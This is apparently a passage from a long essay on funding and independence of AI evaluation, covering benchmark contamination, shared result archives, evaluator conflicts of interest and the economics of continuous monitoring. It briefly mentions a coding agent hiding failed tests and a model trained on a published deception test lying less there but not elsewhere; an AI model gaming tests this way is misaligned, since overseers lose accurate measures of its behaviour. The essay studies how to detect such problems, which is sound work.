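The usual argument is that markets will produce too few records because reading a record doesn't use it up and nobody can stop non-payers from reading it. The argument also assumes that nobody has another reason to pay, but Olson's large user does. The first two premises fit some kinds of record much better than others.

A public leaderboard, which ranks models by their scores, fits the definition of a public good well. Any number of people can consult it, and the scores are short enough for readers to repeat easily. But the operator could put next month's scores behind a password. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar change in radio broadcasts, which were a public good until technology made it possible to exclude listeners.

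A subscription database is a club good. If the ten users in the earlier example can get the record only by subscribing, a price of $40,000 each covers its cost and no one can free ride. Exclusion works better for the full data than for the main findings, because a subscriber can easily tell a friend that a model has started lying more often but can't so easily pass on 50,000 results.

The market still loses some benefit because it prices out people whom the supplier could serve at almost no cost. If 100 academics would each get $500 of value from the database, none would pay $40,000 for a subscription, and $50,000 of benefit would be lost. A cheap academic rate would help, provided that companies couldn't use it too.

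Raw transcripts, the full text of what the evaluator asked and the model answered, are a club good until their owner releases them. After that, nobody can recall the copies. OpenEval, for example, is a free archive of more than 8 million responses to over 225,000 test items. But releasing transcripts also reveals the test questions, which can spoil the questions for later use.

A same-day alert is easier to sell because a company that learns its provider has changed a model can check its software before its customers notice a problem. The alert is a club good for a few hours. Once the news spreads, it becomes a public good and is worth much less. It can also be partly rival, since a trader who hopes to profit from the news gains less if other traders have it too. But the seller can't charge much for telling buyers only that something changed, because they could run their own detector for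 a few dollars a year plus an engineer's time.

A market would probably undersupply a ten-year archive, even though its owner could easily exclude anyone who didn't pay, because many of the people who will need it, such as future researchers and courts, aren't around yet to pay for it. They also can't collect missing records later, because outsiders can't test a closed model once its developer has withdrawn it. This is why the answers that Chen and colleagues saved from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 have lasting value.

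| Record | Does reading it leave less for others? | Can the supplier exclude non-payers? | Type of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public leaderboard | No | Yes, but it chooses not to | Public |
| Subscription database | No | Yes, except from the headlines | Club |
| Raw transcripts | No, but release can spoil the questions | Only before release | Club, then public |
| Same-day alert | Only for rivals such as traders | For a few hours | Club, then public |
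| Ten-year archive | No | Yes, but many users can't pay yet | Public if open, club if locked |

In most of these cases, the supplier decides whether the record is a public good. The stronger case for public funding rests on the record's effects. If a subscriber's complaint leads a developer to fix a deceptive model, everyone who uses the model benefits, and the supplier can't limit that benefit to subscribers. Similarly, a college can refuse to teach people who don't pay, but everyone gains from living in a better-educated society. A bank deciding whether to subscribe will count only the benefit to itself, so a database that improves developers' behaviour will attract too little money even if only subscribers can access it. It is hard to measure how often databases have this effect.

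### Test questions wear out

Reading a published test does not harm it, but training a model on it can ruin it. The model may learn the answers, and its score then no longer shows how it would handle an unfamiliar problem. A published test is therefore less like a public good than like what economists call a common-pool resource, such as a fish stock, which is open to everyone but can run out. Results from before the training remain valid, but the questions are less useful for testing the next model.

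The software benchmark SWE-bench Verified became less useful in this way. It contains 500 problems taken from bug reports in open-source Python projects, and a model has to fix each bug without seeing the tests that check its work. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. By February 2026 the company had stopped reporting scores on it, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the reasons.

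OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. Each model could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the task for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number. OpenAI also noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't specify. The model's reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from information about a later version of the software.

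This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the material, but it does not show how much their scores rose as a result. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but published no estimate of the difference. We also cannot tell how much of the damage came from publishing the benchmark, because it was built from bug fixes that were already public.

The benchmark had other faults. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many had tests that rejected correct solutions.

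Published questions wear out sooner, and Samuelson's condition has to include the cost of replacing them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a set of questions costs $200,000 to write and lasts five years if kept private but only two if published. Publishing it raises the annual cost from $40,000 to $100,000, so publication is worthwhile only if access to the questions is worth at least $60,000 a year in total to those who benefit.

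OpenAI recommends putting tests behind passwords, writing new ones privately, and using canary strings. A canary string is a distinctive piece of text that helps developers find a test and remove it from their training data, but it works only if they look for it. Passwords give better protection, though an evaluator still has to send the questions to the developer's API each time it tests a closed model. The developer could keep those questions, even though it doesn't receive the answers.

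The drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't check whether a test is any good. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after examining the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro's public portion. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, while a separate review by software engineers found 249. The reviewers needed the instructions, tests and reference solutions. If the benchmark's owner had kept all of these secret, users would have had to trust the owner to find the faults.

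OpenAI is not a neutral judge of these benchmarks, because they grade its own models. Its audit of SWE-bench Verified concentrated on problems that its model often failed, so it was likely to find overly strict tests and miss overly lenient ones. The later audit did find lenient tests, which the engineers chose as the most common fault in 9.4% of the tasks. The tasks are public, so anyone who doubts the findings can repeat the work.

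For continuous monitoring, I think the reasons to hide questions still in use outweigh the reasons to publish them. A long record depends on asking the same questions every time. If a developer trained a model on a published test for deception, the model might lie less on the test but just as much elsewhere, and the record would show an improvement that hadn't happened. The evaluator could let a few outside reviewers inspect the questions in confidence, then publish the questions and transcripts once it retires the test.

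An evaluator could also publish half of the questions at the start and keep a similar half private. If a later model deceived users on 2% of the public questions and 8% of the private ones, the evaluator could reasonably suspect that the public half no longer measured deception reliably. But splitting the questions leaves fewer in each half, so the evaluator would miss smaller differences.

### Every Eval Ever

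Every Eval Ever is the EvalEval Coalition's free collection of evaluation results, and anyone can contribute to it. The coalition launched it in February 2026. The coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* gives the group's size as more than 500 people.

The collection stores each evaluation run in a JSON file, a machine-readable text format. The file records who ran the test, whether they work for the model's developer, which model they tested and how they accessed it. It also has fields for settings such as temperature and for how to interpret the score. A companion file can hold the individual prompts and answers, including an agent's use of tools. Contributors can leave many of the fields blank, and software can convert results from three common testing tools into this format.

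Contributors can't alter a record once the project has accepted it. They correct a mistake by adding a new record that points to the old one, and conflicting results remain side by side. Keeping conflicting results is useful because the same model can get very different scores on what looks like the same test. Meta's LLaMA 65B, for example, scored 63.7 on a general-knowledge benchmark with one testing program and 48.8 with another. Someone who didn't know the software differed could easily mistake that gap for a change in the model.

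By May 4, 2026, the collection held about 230,000 results covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Many of those benchmarks are variations on popular ones, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. Other projects already reuse the records. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) combines them with other data to show how well developers and evaluators document 101,843 results. This use does not reduce what is available to others.

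Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning all 230,000 evaluations in the collection would cost between about $4,000 and $370,000. They assume that an evaluation has 1,000 questions, each with 100 tokens of input and 20 of output. One evaluation costs 1.8 cents at the lowest prices and $1.60 with an expensive model and an AI grader. They consider even the higher total conservative, because it leaves out the extra cost of agents, reasoning models and repeated runs.

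However, nobody would rerun the whole collection, so the saving from sharing depends on how many tests people skip because they trust a result in it. If ten teams each avoided rerunning 5% of the collection, at the researchers' middle estimate of 96 cents per evaluation, they would save about $110,000 between them. Sharing costly agent tests would save much more, since five teams that each reused a $40,000 set of agent runs would save $200,000 in total.

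Every Eval Ever is a useful library of past scores, but not yet a good way to follow an endpoint over time. More than 98% of its results don't identify the platform that served the model, so readers usually can't tell which endpoint someone tested. Contributors can also leave out the date of the test, although they must give the date they created the record. About 71% of the results came through alphaXiv, a website for research papers, and papers usually report a test only once. The format already has a place for the platform and the test date, so evaluators who monitor endpoints could supply both.

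Olson also explained how a project like this can get built when nobody would otherwise have enough reason to build it. An organisation can attract contributors by giving them something that free riders don't get. Every Eval Ever lets anyone read its records, but offers substantial contributors co-authorship of its research papers. This has worked well for starting the collection, though credit on a paper may be a weaker reason to keep updating it for ten years.

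### Selling information, and giving some away

Even when an evaluator can exclude people who don't pay, information is hard to sell. The economist Kenneth Arrow explained in 1962 that buyers don't know what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay. If an evaluator tells a company that its coding agent has begun hiding failed tests, it has given the finding away. If the evaluator says only that it has found something serious, the company has to decide whether to pay without knowing what it will get.

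A subscription avoids much of this problem, because the customer pays for a year of findings before either side knows what they will be. Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance that an unnoticed change in a model will cost it $1 million that year, and expects the monitor to catch the change in time. The subscription is then worth up to $50,000 a year to the company. If it puts the chance at 1%, the subscription is worth up to $10,000. To choose between these estimates, the company needs to know how often models change and how much harm results, which it could learn from a good shared record.

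A subscriber may also struggle to tell whether an evaluator is doing its job. If a model's behaviour doesn't change for a year, a careful evaluator and one that ran no tests could send the same monthly reports. Keeping the test questions secret makes the two even harder to tell apart. Evaluators therefore need a reputation for good work, which they can earn by publishing some of their results.

One objection to the whole public-good argument is that private demand produces public records as a by-product. About 16,000 results in Every Eval Ever, or 7% of the total, come from two companies, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis. OpenAI audited two programming benchmarks for its own purposes, and outsiders can now use its findings.

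British lighthouses are a much older precedent. Their operators could not charge ships for seeing a light, but ports could charge ships for docking, and these dues often financed the lighthouses. An evaluator might similarly sell private tests and use the income to publish general results, though buying the tests would be voluntary, unlike paying the dues.

Markets can produce open records, as the objection shows, but they may not produce enough of them or the right ones. Records published as a by-product of a business depend on what its paying customers want. For instance, the data from Artificial Analysis combines ability scores with prices and response times, which help a customer choose a model but reveal little about whether it deceives people. In Every Eval Ever as a whole, five companies account for 23 of the 24 most frequently tested systems. A company can also stop publishing results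 when they no longer serve its purposes, as OpenAI did with its SWE-bench Verified scores. Donors may be slow to step in if they think industry is already paying.

Publishing results for free can help an evaluator's competitors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a shopping centre that provides free parking and pays for it through the prices in its shops. A second centre opens next door without a car park, lets its customers use the first centre's, and charges less. In the same way, a consultancy that runs no tests could download an evaluator's free results and sell cheaper advice based on them. To protect its income, the evaluator would have to withhold some results, most likely the newest and most detailed.

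## What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator that cannot support itself by selling its results needs other funding, often from people with a stake in what it reports. Funding is only one source of influence, though. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an independent evaluation as one in which the evaluators can use their own judgement and publish their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their infrastructure. Such influence can come through ownership, payment, control over publication, staff ties, donors' interests and the hope of future access, and an evaluator protected from one of these may still be exposed to another.

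### Six conditions

Evaluators should not belong to a company whose models they test. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that they should hold no equity in it. A rival's stake in the evaluator can also be a problem. In November 2026, OpenAI named the AI company Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before, so even if Goodfire had no obligations to OpenAI, it would have a shareholder that would gain from a bad report about OpenAI. Bak-Coleman (2026) raises this case in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, but notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

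Whether a developer funds an evaluator is not always clear-cut, because developers can provide free services instead of money. METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies, but it uses their free tokens.

An unpaid evaluator may still lack control over what it publishes. METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 was unpaid, but Anthropic could review and edit the draft before METR signed off on the final text, as METR (2026) disclosed. Two months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from this study, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell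 readers which of them depended on missing evidence. Such redaction stops outsiders from checking the evaluator's conclusions, but a right to edit is more worrying because it can change the conclusions themselves.

Ties between an evaluator's staff and the developer include past jobs, job offers, friendships and marriages. According to Bak-Coleman, one of the METR evaluators on the November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The person writing a report may hope to work for the developer even if their own organisation takes no money from it.

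Donors can have a financial interest in an evaluator's findings. Suppose a donor owns $1 billion of shares in a developer and gives an evaluator $10 million. A report that lowers the share price by 2% costs the donor $20 million, twice the grant. Even if the donor never mentions this to the evaluator, they have a financial reason to prefer lenient evaluators.

Finally, an evaluator that works inside a company usually wants to be invited back. The researcher Meredith Whittaker, whose work Adan and colleagues draw on, argued in 2021 that people who depend on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid unwelcome findings even if nobody censors them. Evaluators who buy API access like any other customer face less of this pressure, though a developer might still cut them off under its terms of service.

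### AEF-1 and the open letter

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, included some of these conditions in its 2025 standard, AEF-1, which applies to one evaluation at a time. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators must at least be free to send the model any questions they choose, and should ideally have access to its internals. They need enough computing power to explore and repeat their tests, and enough time to be thorough. They must decide the evaluation's scope and methods and how the results are presented, and they must be open about their methods.

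Two more conditions deal with conflicts of interest. The developer must not have had organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts. One item on a checklist is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or one of its direct competitors.

METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.1 would probably not meet all of these criteria. METR had access to the model for ten business days, relied heavily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and called its own assessment preliminary. Anthropic's right to edit the draft is also hard to reconcile with the evaluator's control over presentation.

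Embedded evaluators need stricter terms because they depend more on the company. On September 18, 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for such evaluators, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter sets five conditions.

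The evaluator must be meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. No frontier developer may own or govern it, and it may not have other significant business with frontier developers or accept payment that depends on its findings. A flat fee from the developer would meet these conditions, even though an evaluator that hopes for repeat business has a reason to please the developer. A minority investment like Anthropic's in Goodfire might also meet them, since it need not amount to owning or governing the evaluator.

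Companies should also embed several evaluators with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff. Anthropic has begun to do this by engaging METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

The condition on transparency covers methods, findings, access and contract terms. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and only for a limited time. Anthropic's reason for its redactions in November would probably qualify, but the letter would require them to expire.

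Evaluators also need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that continues after they publish unflattering findings. The letter proposes this to address the risk of losing future access, but a developer could quietly decline to invite a critic back, and its reason would be hard to prove.

The last condition is that the evaluator has the same access as the company's highly privileged staff, with exceptions for customers' data. This includes using the same tools and physical spaces and talking privately with relevant employees.

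Eight months before the letter, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed safeguards modelled more closely on financial auditing. Disclosure of financial relationships would be mandatory, possibly through a public register of conflicts. Cooling-off periods would make people wait before moving between developers and auditors. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, a greater danger when a company can choose among several. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

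| Condition | AEF-1 | Open letter | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | No control by the developer; disclosure of competitors' stakes | No ownership or governance by frontier developers | Disclosure of financial relationships |
| Payment | No financial control by the developer | No payment that depends on findings | Disclosure, and a search for other ways to pay |
| Publication | Evaluator decides how to present results | Full editorial control; limited, temporary redactions | Company can correct factual errors; full report goes to its board |
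| Staff ties | Disclosure of simultaneous jobs | Disclosure and mitigation of conflicts | Cooling-off periods in both directions |
| Donors' interests | Donors' stakes can stay undisclosed, according to Bak-Coleman | General duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts | Disclosure of financial relationships |
| Future access | Not addressed, according to Bak-Coleman | Protection from retaliation | Standard terms against auditor shopping |

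The three documents agree on many points, but the groups behind them overlap. Conrad Stosz of Transluce is the lead author of AEF-1, a co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing* and a signatory of the letter. METR (2025) reported that its staff contributed to AEF-1, which METR also uses. So evaluators have largely written the rules for judging their own independence, and those rules are still voluntary.

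### The case against METR

METR is a hard case because it does well on the conditions that are easiest to check. It takes no cash from developers, refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction, and publishes its conflict-of-interest policy. Its critics think the remaining ties matter more.

In an essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators such as METR employee-like access, and cited as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) responds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that bank supervisors work for the government and cannot be removed by the bank, whereas Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes.

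Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Gyges thinks that by the same standard METR would probably have to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic.

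The financial part of the criticism is weaker. Gyges points out that free tokens have a cash value, and METR would have to buy them if developers stopped supplying them. But Gyges also suspects that a $10 million grant to METR from a programme at RAND, a research organisation, was a disguised gift from Coefficient Giving. This large charity funded the RAND programme, and its main donors have invested in Anthropic. The charity's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges admits having no proof that Coefficient Giving meant the money for METR. Even if it did not, the money still came originally from investors in a company METR assesses, so the concern about donors does not depend on the accusation.

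Curi (2026) reports in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead investigators in METR's inquiry into an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR responded that he joined after the investigation had ended. That rules out a conflict from the board seat during the inquiry, unless his appointment was already under discussion.

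In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman criticises the whole field because billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Page Hedley, for example, advised OpenAI on policy and ran an AI programme at a charity before co-founding the evaluator Guidelight. Bak-Coleman argues that readers would not trust an oil-industry watchdog with the same ties to BP and Shell, so they have no reason to trust AI evaluators. Bak-Coleman stresses that this argument is about structure and public trust, and does not depend on anyone acting in bad faith.

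The second post looks for gaps in AEF-1. Its opening example is an evaluator who used to work at the developer, gave his shares to his sister, takes money from a charity run by an investor in the developer, and receives a generous job offer from the developer halfway through the evaluation. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on the checklist would catch any of this. The employment question covers only jobs held at the same time, so METR could truthfully answer "no" for the evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic. It also misses Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and later contributed to a METR report that assessed OpenAI. Scientific journals commonly ask about earlier years, and PNAS, for instance, counts interests from the previous 48 months.

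A few extra questions about recent jobs, pending offers and relatives' shares would close most of the gaps in the example. The structural argument is harder to answer, because no checklist can change where the field's money and experts come from.

### How good are the replies?

METR's defenders can point out that much of the evidence against it comes from its own disclosures. METR published the sentence about social ties that Gyges quotes, and Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's assessment. An organisation that wanted to hide its conflicts would not publish them. But readers learn from a disclosure only that a conflict exists, and they have little basis for judging how much it affected the findings when most of the key evidence is redacted.

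The second reply is that the field is small. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that AI researchers have always been a close-knit group, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. This explains why the ties exist and is a fair objection to banning them entirely, but it does not justify letting people with close ties make the final judgement. When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write medical guidelines, panel members with a relevant commercial tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects. An evaluator could similarly let a former OpenAI employee explain how OpenAI's systems work while someone else decides what to conclude.

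METR also has its own test, which requires staff to write down every potential conflict of the people working on an assessment and how those people contributed. Staff then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it all would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This test is better than AEF-1's checklist because an evaluator can't pass it just by satisfying a fixed list of questions. However, METR's own staff have to imagine the outsider's reaction, and the test as Bak-Coleman quotes it covers the conflicts of staff on a particular assessment but leaves out donors. METR could make the test much more convincing by asking real outsiders, and Gyges suggests hiring an accounting firm to review its conflicts in public.

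METR's published work is the best evidence of its independence. In May 2026 it reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) criticised the argument's rigour and said that a staff survey on the use of AI provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. Anthropic still gave METR deeper access that autumn. This counts against the claim that METR is too close to Anthropic, or too afraid of losing access, to criticise it. But this is only one company's reaction to one critical review, and outsiders cannot see any criticism that METR may have softened or dropped.

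Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, doubts that anyone is ready to audit these companies. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science of losing control of AI has no settled methods yet and few clear claims to verify, so the evidence should be public. Other experts could then check the evaluator's reasoning, and readers would have less need to trust the evaluator. The November redactions show that embedded evaluation is still far from this level of transparency.

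### Independence without capacity

Gyges also objects that METR, with about 35 employees, is far too small to watch a company that employs thousands. This objection is about capacity, and it would hold even if METR had no ties to Anthropic. Anthropic's own safety researchers, by contrast, have plenty of access and resources but no independence.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the November assessment at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, with around fifteen staff interviews. That is a little over half a year of one person's time, which may be enough to answer one well-defined question but could not provide continuous supervision. Money is probably not METR's main constraint, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. It also has to find people who can do the work.

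Adan and colleagues distinguish three things an evaluator needs. Autonomy is freedom of judgement and publication, operational capability is the means to run and repeat tests, and continuity is the ability to keep going. In a 2025 international testing exercise led by Singapore and Britain, researchers from Kenya's AI Safety Institute designed tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. There is no record of Kenya running any of the models. The Kenyan researchers influenced the questions but may not have been able to repeat the tests alone.

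The same researchers studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams that controlled a test's design but not the infrastructure had at most partial independence. This partly follows from their definitions, which count the ability to sustain testing as part of independence. Their distinction between types of support is still useful. They treat a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, but a provider's free credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. METR's free tokens would also be only partly under its control. The distinction matters for continuous monitoring because an evaluator that loses its credits halfway through a record may have to stop testing.

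### What each condition costs

Refusing free tokens is expensive. In the worked budget for monthly testing of 20 models, the tests account for $1.2 million of the $2.2 million annual total. If API fees made up $1 million of the testing cost, accepting free tokens would cut the cash an evaluator needs from $2.2 million to $1.2 million a year. Refusing investment from frontier developers also rules out some of the richest potential backers.

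An evaluator that controls what it publishes gets less access, because developers will show more if they can demand redactions. An evaluator that insists on publishing everything may therefore see little of importance. Negotiating the terms also takes time and lawyers, and large organisations have more of both.

Cooling-off periods reduce the number of people an evaluator can assign to an assessment. Suppose an assessment needs five people at $200,000 a year each, and two of them left the developer within the past year. Under a two-year rule, the evaluator would have to replace those two with other staff, at a combined $400,000 a year, and find them different work. A similar rule for staff moving from evaluators to developers would make hiring harder, because candidates would have to wait after leaving before they could take a well-paid job at a developer. Embedding several evaluators in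 each company, as the open letter recommends, would multiply the demand for the same few experts.

An evaluator needs savings or long-term grants to protect itself against losing access. One that spends $2.2 million a year and fears losing its income for two years after an unwelcome report needs $4.4 million in reserve before it publishes. Strict rules about donors make that money harder to raise. METR already declines donations from employees of frontier developers, who are among the people most likely to have both money and an interest in AI safety. Excluding everyone with a large investment in AI would rule out many more such people and leave evaluators to persuade donors who have less reason to care about the subject.

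## Whether grants and sales can sustain monitoring

Most of the tests that frontier developers cite when they release a model are their own. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examines 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe new models and report safety tests. It traces every evaluation cited in them to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 from outsiders, or roughly two per card.

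The same outside evaluators work with multiple developers, and some take money from developers they help to evaluate. A few charities, companies and governments supply most of the funding. Researchers found that this concentration was significantly higher than chance would produce.

In an invented example of such a comparison, 20 grants come from a pool of ten funders, and concentration is measured as the sum of the squares of each funder's share of the grants. A perfectly even split gives 0.1. If each grant is equally likely to come from any of the ten funders, the sum averages about 0.145. If three funders made six grants each and two others made one each, the sum would be 0.275, which chance would rarely produce.

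A significant result is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show how much losing one funder would hurt an evaluator. The result could also have an innocent explanation if few funders care about this work. The mapping covers only the ties that evaluators and funders disclose. More importantly for monitoring, developers write system cards around the time of a model's launch. Monthly testing after launch would not appear in the card, so the mapping doesn't show how much money, if any, goes to continuous monitoring.

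### Grants pay for projects

In the worked budget, monthly testing of 20 models cost $2.2 million a year with no end date, but many grants are for a fixed period. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' donations, gave the nonprofit Apart Research $200,000 for a six-month task force to test how models manipulate people. The results were for the EU AI Office, which needed them before it gained new enforcement powers in August. Another Founders Pledge grant paid FAR.AI to develop manipulation tests for the same office. In both cases, private donors paid for work that a public authority needed. But a model can become more manipulative after a six-month grant ends, and the grant does not fund the testing that would detect the change.

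*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, from the University of Oxford, lists grants to third parties as one of four ways to develop evaluations, alongside work by governments, their contractors and AI companies. It also mentions that the distinction between developing a test and conducting it can be unclear. The distinction is fairly clear in a monitor's finances, because developing a test is mostly a one-off cost, while the cost of conducting it recurs.

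Funders have several reasons to prefer one-off costs. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), they allocate money based on benchmark scores, market adoption, media sentiment and past incidents. An evaluator that spends a year confirming that a model has not changed gives them little of this information. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, wrote in a call for proposals that keeping independent scrutiny meaningful would require advances in infrastructure, audit protocols and ways of giving evaluators access. These are all worth building, but someone also has to run them afterwards.

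Upkeep costs also accumulate. Suppose a foundation has $2 million a year, and each new tracker costs $500,000 to build and $300,000 a year to maintain. If the foundation launches one tracker a year and maintains them all, by the sixth year it is spending $1.5 million on the five old ones and $500,000 on the new one. In the seventh year it can't launch another without dropping one. A foundation that wants to keep trying new ideas therefore has a good reason to refuse to fund upkeep and may hope that another funder will take it on, but if every funder does this, the tracker closes.

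A tracker that depends on renewing its grants is unlikely to survive long term, even if each renewal is fairly likely. A tracker that needs a new grant every year, with an 80% chance of getting it, has a 13% chance (0.8⁹) of surviving the nine renewals needed for a ten-year record. If it had two funders who decided independently, and either could cover the year alone, the chance would rise to 69%. Independent funders are hard to find when funding is concentrated, since two foundations that depend on the same fortune are likely to cut back together.

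*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, gives an extreme example of uneven income. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety methods, had revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. It spent $2.9 million in 2024, and its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. The revenue figures may exaggerate the drop, because American nonprofits often record a multi-year grant in the year the donor commits to it. Still, at its 2024 rate of spending, Redwood's remaining assets would last a little over two years.

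METR is far more financially secure. At the worked budget's $200,000 per person, its 35 or so staff would cost $7 million a year, so the $71 million in commitments it raised in 2026 would pay them for about ten years if it neither grew nor raised salaries. The same money would cover the 20-model monitoring programme for 32 years. Yet METR has concentrated on assessing new models and the companies that make them, which suggests that a shortage of grants only partly explains why continuous monitoring is rare. Donors and evaluators may think other work matters more, and they could be right as long as the most dangerous models are still unreleased.

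Some nonprofits supplement grants by selling their expertise. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants and puts any profit into its mission, mainly public research. Such sales can pay for public work, but an evaluator with a 20% profit margin would need $11 million in sales to fund $2.2 million of monitoring, and its best people would spend much of their time on clients' questions.

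Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares. Gains increase what it can spend on research, but an industry slump could reduce its savings at the same time as its clients and donors have less money.

### Public trackers that stopped

DailyBench ended over a cost of $5 a day, or $1,825 a year, which is a trivial sum for a foundation or an AI company. The project probably needed an owner with a budget for it more than a rich owner.

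Hugging Face owned the Open LLM Leaderboard, which it created after one of its teams tried to reproduce the published scores of several models and found it nearly impossible. The company tested every model on the same questions in the same way. In *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, Hugging Face staff reported more than 2 million visitors in ten months and about 300,000 monthly users. By then, models' scores no longer differed much, so the team switched to harder tests in June 2024.

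The leaderboard was popular but understaffed. In a discussion on Hugging Face, a maintainer wrote that the team was "stretched quite thin" and hoped to hire an intern. The team had also paused discussions about contamination, which occurs when models train on test questions, while it worked on other software. The leaderboard evaluated more than 11,000 models, and Hugging Face now lists it as archived.

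When the leaderboard was retired in March 2025, burtenshaw, a user of the site, welcomed the many community leaderboards that remained and argued that sharing the work was more sustainable than relying on one company. An angry commenter replied that these were no substitute, because they mostly covered the big providers' models and left independent developers with nowhere to compare their own. The commenter accepted that large models were expensive to test and suggested a paid leaderboard for them.

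Ai2, a nonprofit AI research institute, announced that it would archive its leaderboard in mid-May 2025, keeping past results on display but taking no new submissions. Ai2 gave no reason in its notice. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, by contrast, paused to work on reliability.

These leaderboards mostly measured ability. Closing them did limited damage to the record of open models, because anyone can rerun the tests, but a gap in the record of closed models would be permanent.

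### How private tests pay for a public ranking

First on burtenshaw's list of alternatives was Chatbot Arena, which became a company the next month and is now called Arena. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena converts the votes into scores, so that the chance of model A beating model B depends on the gap between their scores, R_A and R_B:

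P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of its contests with the other model, leaving ties aside.

The ranking began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. LMArena, as it was known for a time, said that becoming a company would give it the resources to maintain and improve the platform. In September 2025, it began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, offering detailed analyses of users' feedback, samples of that feedback for checking the analyses, and agreed delivery dates. It promised to keep the public leaderboard free and to evaluate all released models by the same method, regardless of commercial interests.

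Arena gives visitors free access to models in return for votes. Once it has the votes, publishing a ranking costs almost nothing, and the ranking advertises its paid service. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their positions when they launch models. A developer that cares about its position has a reason to pay for more detail on what voters like.

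Arena announced in June 2026 that its revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million, about 45 times the cost of the 20-model monitoring programme. HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that the company raised that sum in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Its valuation in January was $1.7 billion. In April 2026, Arena released almost three years of leaderboard history, covering hundreds of models, as a public dataset, which is evidence that markets can produce shared records.

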